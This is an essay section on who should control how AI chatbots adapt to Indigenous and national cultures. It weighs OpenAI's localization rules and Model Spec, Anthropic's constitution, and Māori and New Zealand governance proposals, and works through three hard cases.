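| Claimant | Ground of the claim | Powers it has now | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It built the model and has to answer for what the model does everywhere | Chooses the training, writes the rules and decides what others may change | Nobody in the culture chose the developer |
| State or organisation that deploys the model | Voters gave the government a mandate, and a school or clinic knows its users | Pays for the service and writes its standing instructions; a state also makes law | It may be in dispute with the people whose culture it adapts to |
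| User | The question concerns her own life | Can ask for a perspective, correct the model or stop using it | She may not belong to the culture, and cannot see what an answer leaves out |
| The people | Self-determination, and authority over its own knowledge | Can withhold material, refuse a licence, run its own chatbot or publicise faults | Its leaders may silence members or claim authority over facts that concern everyone |

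The developer has by far the most power. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and representatives of many departments approve the final version. The company also collects feedback from the public, but the public does not approve changes.

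OpenAI passes much of this power on to those who use its models. It argues that if it trained them to follow only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* also relies on competition to restrain the organisations that build on its models, since users can leave a service that restricts them too much. Competition is weakest in public services, where a government has the best case for deciding how a model adapts. A pupil cannot easily leave the only chatbot their school provides, and a tenant who has to deal with the housing ministry cannot easily avoid the ministry's chatbot.

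A user has the strongest claim to decide how a model helps with her own problem. If a Māori tenant asks for advice that takes account of her wider family, nobody else is better placed to make that choice. This claim doesn't extend to other people's knowledge, so a tourist's request for a village's restricted lament doesn't settle whether the model should provide it. An Indigenous people has strong authority over its own restricted laments, but only weak authority over whether one tenant involves her relatives in an appeal.

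### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains the company's policy on localizing models for particular countries. Few countries can develop a leading model themselves, and governments had told OpenAI that they wanted more than a translation; they wanted "sovereign AI" that they could build with the company. OpenAI is exploring this through its OpenAI for Countries programme. The only pilot named is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

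The central rule is that localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". This rules out most changes to content, and the word "balance" extends the rule to emphasis. Suppose a pupil in Tallinn and a Russian-speaking pupil in Narva both ask about the Soviet annexation of Estonia in 1940. The model could use a different language and example for each, but would have to give both the same facts with the same emphasis.

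OpenAI also promises to disclose changes to the ordinary answer. If the law requires it to leave something out, each affected response will state what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds. For example, a reader might learn that the answer omits a suspect's name because of a court order, and could then look for the name elsewhere.

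These promises cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI only encouraged outside developers, and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to keep to them. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a subscription for educational institutions, so the policy's own example seems to belong to the group for which the promises were optional. OpenAI may have agreed stricter terms with Estonia, but its published rules did not require it to.

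Objectivity is a default that an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI has committed never to use its own behind-the-scenes instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. A ministry that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's technology has made no such commitment, and could tell the model to defend official policy. OpenAI's usage policies would still apply, as would its red lines, which forbid persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and the erosion of civic participation in every deployment. A one-sided account of history would probably not cross those red lines.

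"Balance" also has to be measured against a baseline, and the obvious one is the model's ordinary answer. If that answer is lopsided because outsiders wrote most of the text it came from, the rule preserves the imbalance. Suppose a Sámi parent finds that a chatbot's account of Norwegian schooling barely mentions the boarding schools where the state tried to make Sámi children Norwegian. She is asking for a change of balance, which localization is not allowed to make. OpenAI could correct the answer for everyone, which would be a better remedy, but the policy gives her no right to demand it.

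A national curriculum can skew what pupils learn without falsifying any facts, because it sets how much attention each topic gets. An AI tutor that follows a syllabus with ten lessons on the capital and one on a minority reproduces that imbalance. A pupil who asks about the minority may get a full answer, but pupils who don't ask will never know there was more to learn.

The policy has no obvious place for cultural protocols. It allows for omissions that the law requires, but few protocols are state law. If a localized version withheld a people's restricted story while the ordinary version told it, the two would differ in substance. Withholding the story in every version would be consistent, but this suits only a protocol that excludes all outsiders, not one that depends on who is listening. If a state made the protocol law, OpenAI's notice that something had been omitted could itself reveal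 restricted knowledge. Men who read that an answer omits a women's story about a certain waterhole would learn that the story exists, and in some communities that alone would be a breach.

### The Model Spec of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised its rules under five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, to keep harm to a minimum, to be honest and open, to protect people's agency, and to show care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red-line principles unchanged. The 2025 Spec placed the rule on localization in the section on those principles, so the rule presumably still stands.

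The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec may soon be replaced. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, counts it as the eighth version since May 2024. An Indigenous people that negotiates based on one version may find another in force by the time its council has voted.

In its new principle on social norms, which comes under care, OpenAI tells the model to follow the social and professional norms of the setting. If those norms allow several reasonable courses and the user is likely to want to compare them, the model should briefly set out the important trade-offs. OpenAI also wants the model to consider people other than the user, including those who appear in the work. This could help an Indigenous people when someone else asks about its members. For example, if a nurse asks for help with a letter to a bereaved Aboriginal family, the model might avoid the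 dead man's name in the draft, even though the family never used the chatbot.

But a setting can have more than one set of norms. Hospital staff put the patient's full name on every document to prevent mistakes, while the family may avoid saying it for months. A model told to follow the relevant norms has to decide which ones are relevant, and the family has no say in how it interprets theirs. Worked examples could settle some of these conflicts. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases.

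Other changes discourage the model from guessing about people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. The model should also keep what a user has said separate from what it has inferred about them, according to 日本時事新聞. Under these rules, if a tenant mentions her karani (grandmother), the model should not treat the word as a request for advice on involving elders.

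OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow people's preferences. Users now largely decide a model's manner, while objectivity remains a stronger default. As written, this is close to the division between manner and content that constancy requires. But OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with this balance.

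### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, but leaves Claude to work out what that means in each conversation.

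A rule such as OpenAI's is easier to enforce, since an outsider can put the same question to the localized and ordinary versions and compare the facts in their answers. It is harder to check whether a model did enough to avoid flattening diversity. But a general aim can cover cases that nobody considered when writing the rule. A model that follows the aim might decline to retell a restricted story even though no law or localization policy mentions it.

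The two companies also differ on disclosure. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, regardless of the operator's instructions, so that they can seek help elsewhere. This requirement covers products built by other companies, while OpenAI's promise about localization does not. But Claude need not give the reason, so a user may not learn that a government asked for the restriction. The requirement is also about refusals, so it may not cover an answer that omits a sentence without saying so.

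Neither document gives a people the power to refuse an adaptation that uses its culture.

### When the government is a party to the dispute

Suppose New Zealand's education ministry commissions an AI tutor for schools and wants it to teach, without qualification, that Māori ceded sovereignty in 1840. The English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi differ on this, and the Waitangi Tribunal has found that the northern chiefs did not cede sovereignty.

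If the ministry asked OpenAI to drop the Māori text from ChatGPT itself, OpenAI would have to refuse, because the omission changes the balance of facts. The ministry could then build its own tutor on OpenAI's technology and explicitly instruct the model to omit the text. It could also give no such instruction and write a syllabus that covers only the English text. Or the government could pass a law on what schools may teach. OpenAI's policy would then allow the omission, and each affected answer would carry a notice that information about the Treaty had been removed to comply with the law. Much of the notice's value is that it would embarrass the government. It might also lead a curious pupil to look up the missing information, but it would not teach that information itself.

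In each case the company deals with the ministry, and iwi find out afterwards. The UN Declaration places the duty to consult on states, which have a motive to neglect it. A developer could make consultation a condition of sale, requiring that an Indigenous people's own institutions see the plan and give an answer before it localizes anything that concerns that people. OpenAI already refuses governments some things under its red lines, so it can't argue that it must do whatever a paying government wants.

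A serious objection is that this would let a company in San Francisco tell an elected government how to teach the country's history, which many New Zealanders, including some Māori, would resent. The objection is strongest if the company imposes its own account. It is weaker if the company only declines to remove one side of a documented disagreement, because the ministry can still argue its case in the tutor, in textbooks and elsewhere. A condition that the state consult iwi is milder still, because it holds the state to a standard that New Zealand has endorsed.

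### Māori proposals for public-sector AI

Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, has set out what Māori control over government systems might involve. Its Māori Data Governance Model (2023), which Māori data experts wrote for the public service, covers how agencies collect, protect, share, reuse, classify and return Māori data.

In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga added a framework for AI. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reported that the safeguards include regular monitoring for bias, clear accountability, openness about algorithms, and the ability to exit or change a system if prejudice and stereotyping emerge. Te Kāhui Raraunga also proposed a whole-of-government AI policy and related data standards, an independent monitoring body, and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. Its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere,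 said people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI. She said the aim was "distinction" in the global market, with New Zealand known for ethical AI, and not restriction.

In the housing chatbot example, an iwi could learn from the register that the ministry uses the chatbot. The monitoring body could then pose as different tenants, ask the chatbot the same questions, and count how often its answers differ. If the test showed problems that the vendor would not fix, the ministry could end the contract.

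A right to exit is of little use if the ministry has not prepared to leave, for example if it has stored years of case notes in the vendor's format and dismissed the staff who used to answer the telephone. If only the agency can invoke the right, an iwi that objects still has to persuade the agency to do so. A trigger worded as "prejudice and stereotyping" could also miss the fault that hurt the tenant most in the audit, the missing appeal deadline, because an answer can omit the deadline without using offensive language.

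In August 2026 the New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* argued for similar measures. The Commission, a publicly funded body independent of the government, wants the country to treat AI as infrastructure, with long-term planning and public accountability. Its two central recommendations are a national digital infrastructure strategy and a national approach to assessing risk, both based on human rights and the Treaty. The risk assessment would cover private companies as well as agencies. The Commission also wants a register of public-sector algorithms, a system for reporting harm from AI, an AI safety institute, and Treaty-based impact assessments when agencies buy AI.

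The Commission asks for complaints procedures that are open to groups as well as individuals, which would matter a great deal for cultural adaptation. A single tenant sees only her own answer, so she cannot complain that other people were given a deadline she wasn't. An iwi that collects answers from fifty tenants can compare them and complain about the difference.

The Commission's text varies on how much power Māori should have. Its executive summary calls Māori data sovereignty "foundational" and requires, at a minimum, that Māori have meaningful influence over how systems are governed and used. In a foreword, Dayle Takitimu, the Commission's Indigenous Rights Governance Partner, writes that AI systems affecting Māori rights directly engage free, prior and informed consent. An iwi with a great deal of influence over a chatbot could still fail to prevent its launch, whereas a consent requirement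 would let the iwi stop it.

New Zealand's government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments by agencies. Those that sign its 2020 Algorithm Charter agree, among other things, to bring a Māori perspective into how they develop and use algorithms. Te Kāhui Raraunga wants the charter overhauled. In 2025 the government added advisory guidance on AI for the public service. Te Kāhui Raraunga asked agencies to build its framework into their policies, but ten months later the Commission was still recommending a register of algorithms, which suggests that the government had not adopted that part of the framework. Wide voluntary adoption is unlikely, given that Taiuru found that most of the public bodies he questioned assigned no staff time to Māori data.

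### What binds anyone

New Zealand case law supports a stronger claim to Māori involvement than the guidance does. In 2021 Te Pou Matakana, a Māori agency that funds health and social services, asked the Ministry of Health for records of Māori who had not been vaccinated against Covid-19, so that its providers could reach them. The ministry refused to release much of the data, and the High Court ordered it to reconsider. Takitimu infers from the case that whenever a statutory power affects Māori interests, officials must use it in accordance with the Treaty of Waitangi, even if the statute doesn't mention the Treaty. She concludes that the Crown is legally obliged to engage with Māori in decisions about developing and governing AI.

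That conclusion goes well beyond the facts of the case, which concerned one ministry's refusal to share one set of records. The extension is reasonable, because a ministry that adapts a chatbot for Māori is using public power to make a decision about them. A later court could still confine the ruling to health data, and Parliament could legislate around it. Either way, the duty falls on the Crown, so it could affect the education ministry's tutor but not the ordinary chatbot that a teenager in Kaitaia uses on her phone.

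The United Nations made AI the theme of the International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025. A year later, Park and Gio Lugo Miole, researchers at the United Nations University, called for recognition of Indigenous peoples' "meaningful authority" over how developers build and use AI with Indigenous data, languages and cultural materials. They wrote as experts in an opinion article, so their call does not commit the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, its Expert Mechanism or any state. The Forum and the Expert Mechanism can put pressure on governments but cannot give orders to developers.

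The main pressure on OpenAI to keep its promises is the risk to its reputation. The promises may also have legal weight, because consumer law in the United States and elsewhere forbids companies to deceive their customers. But an iwi that objects to how a chatbot presents its culture is often not a customer, and would have trouble showing that the company deceived it. A contract such as Te Hiku Media's licence is more dependable, but it only works with a developer that needs something from the people.

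### Three hard cases for community authority

Even a well-organised people with a binding agreement would have to decide how far its authority goes. That authority is most open to doubt in the following cases.

A museum wants a chatbot to explain its carvings to visitors. Two hapū tell different stories about the ancestor that one carving depicts. One hapū offers its version for the chatbot, but the other considers that version an insult to its lineage and wants it left out.

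A tribal council runs a health chatbot for its members and has it refer questions about contraception to the user's older female relatives. A 19-year-old woman wants a medical answer and doesn't want her aunts to know she is asking.

The last case dates from 1977, when the International Whaling Commission banned the hunting of bowhead whales off Alaska because scientists estimated that no more than about two thousand were left. Iñupiat hunters replied that observers on the edge of the ice missed the whales that travelled under it or far from shore. Surveys with underwater microphones later showed that the hunters were right, and estimates rose to several thousand. A chatbot asked in 1977 how many bowheads there were would have had to decide how to treat these conflicting accounts.

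The main instruments of control differ in when they apply and who has to act. Consent requires an Indigenous people's approval before an adaptation goes ahead, while a veto lets it go ahead unless they object. A veto therefore favours developers, because a tribal office with two employees may not read the message in time to object. An audit tests the model's answers before or after release. Disclosure means telling users what was adapted and who requested it. Withdrawal ends an adaptation already in use.

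| Instrument | The divided hapū | The woman who wants a medical answer | The number of whales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Partly: each hapū can agree to the use of its own version | No: the council cannot agree on her behalf to keep facts from her | No, except for restricted knowledge offered as evidence |
| Veto | Poorly: either hapū can silence the other | Harmful if it covers what she may learn | Harmful: it would hide a figure that others need |
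| Audit | Partly: it shows whose version visitors hear | Partly: it shows what members are not told | Yes, if hunters are among the auditors |
| Disclosure | Yes: the answer names whose account it gives | Yes, if the notice leads to the ordinary answer | Yes: the answer gives both estimates and their basis |
| Withdrawal | Yes: both can try an arrangement and end it | Yes, if she can leave the adaptation on her own | No |

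Consent and veto both depend on there being a single people with a single answer. If the museum accepts one hapū's consent as enough, it sides with that hapū. If it waits for both, either can suppress a story that belongs to the other. The museum could ask each to consent to its own account and have the chatbot attribute both, but the offended hapū objects to visitors hearing the rival version at all. No instrument removes that disagreement, but a trial period would lower the stakes, since either side could end the arrangement after six months and the museum could remove a standing instruction in minutes. The museum should not train a model on either version until the two hapū have settled the matter, because training would be hard to undo.

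The council may believe, with good reason, that young women are better off talking to their aunts than to a machine, and it is entitled to have its health chatbot suggest that. But facts about contraception are not the tribe's knowledge, and the woman bears the consequences. The UN Declaration guarantees its rights equally to men and women, which also counts against a rule that keeps medical facts from her. The chatbot should tell her that the council recommends speaking to a relative, and give her the medical answer if she still wants it. It should also keep her question from the council so that she can choose freely.

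An example in the October Model Spec raises a similar problem. A user who once asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model simply places the order or flatly refuses. The approved reply asks whether she wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding. That approach would work well for a woman who had set the chatbot to involve her family and then asked about something private. It works less well when the council chose the setting, because she made no earlier request to which she could make an exception.

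The dispute over the whale count shows why a people should be able to challenge a fact but not control it. A chatbot that presented the scientists' figure as settled would have misinformed everyone. If it had given the hunters' view only to Iñupiat users, the officials who set the quota would not have heard the one argument that might have changed their minds. If the Iñupiat had been able to veto the official figure, their hunters could not have read the estimate they had to refute. The best answer would have given both estimates and explained how the observers counted and what the hunters said the observers had missed. If the surveys had contradicted the hunters, the chatbot should have reported that too, in the same words to everyone.

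Audits work here only if the auditors know the subject. In 1977, an auditor checking the chatbot against published papers would have marked the official figure as correct and the hunters' objection as an error. Te Hiku had the same problem with the standard benchmark for its speech models.

Consent and veto perform poorly in all three cases mostly because of which cases were chosen, so the results are weak evidence against community authority in general. The cases concern a community without a common position, a member's own body, and a fact about the world, where a collective's claim is weakest. In a simpler case, a people agrees that outsiders should not hear a particular ceremony, and a developer wants its chatbot to explain the ceremony to tourists. With disclosure, the tourists would learn whose ceremony it was, and an audit would confirm that the chatbot had described it accurately,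 but the tourists would already have heard it. Only a refusal that the developer has to respect beforehand would prevent that.
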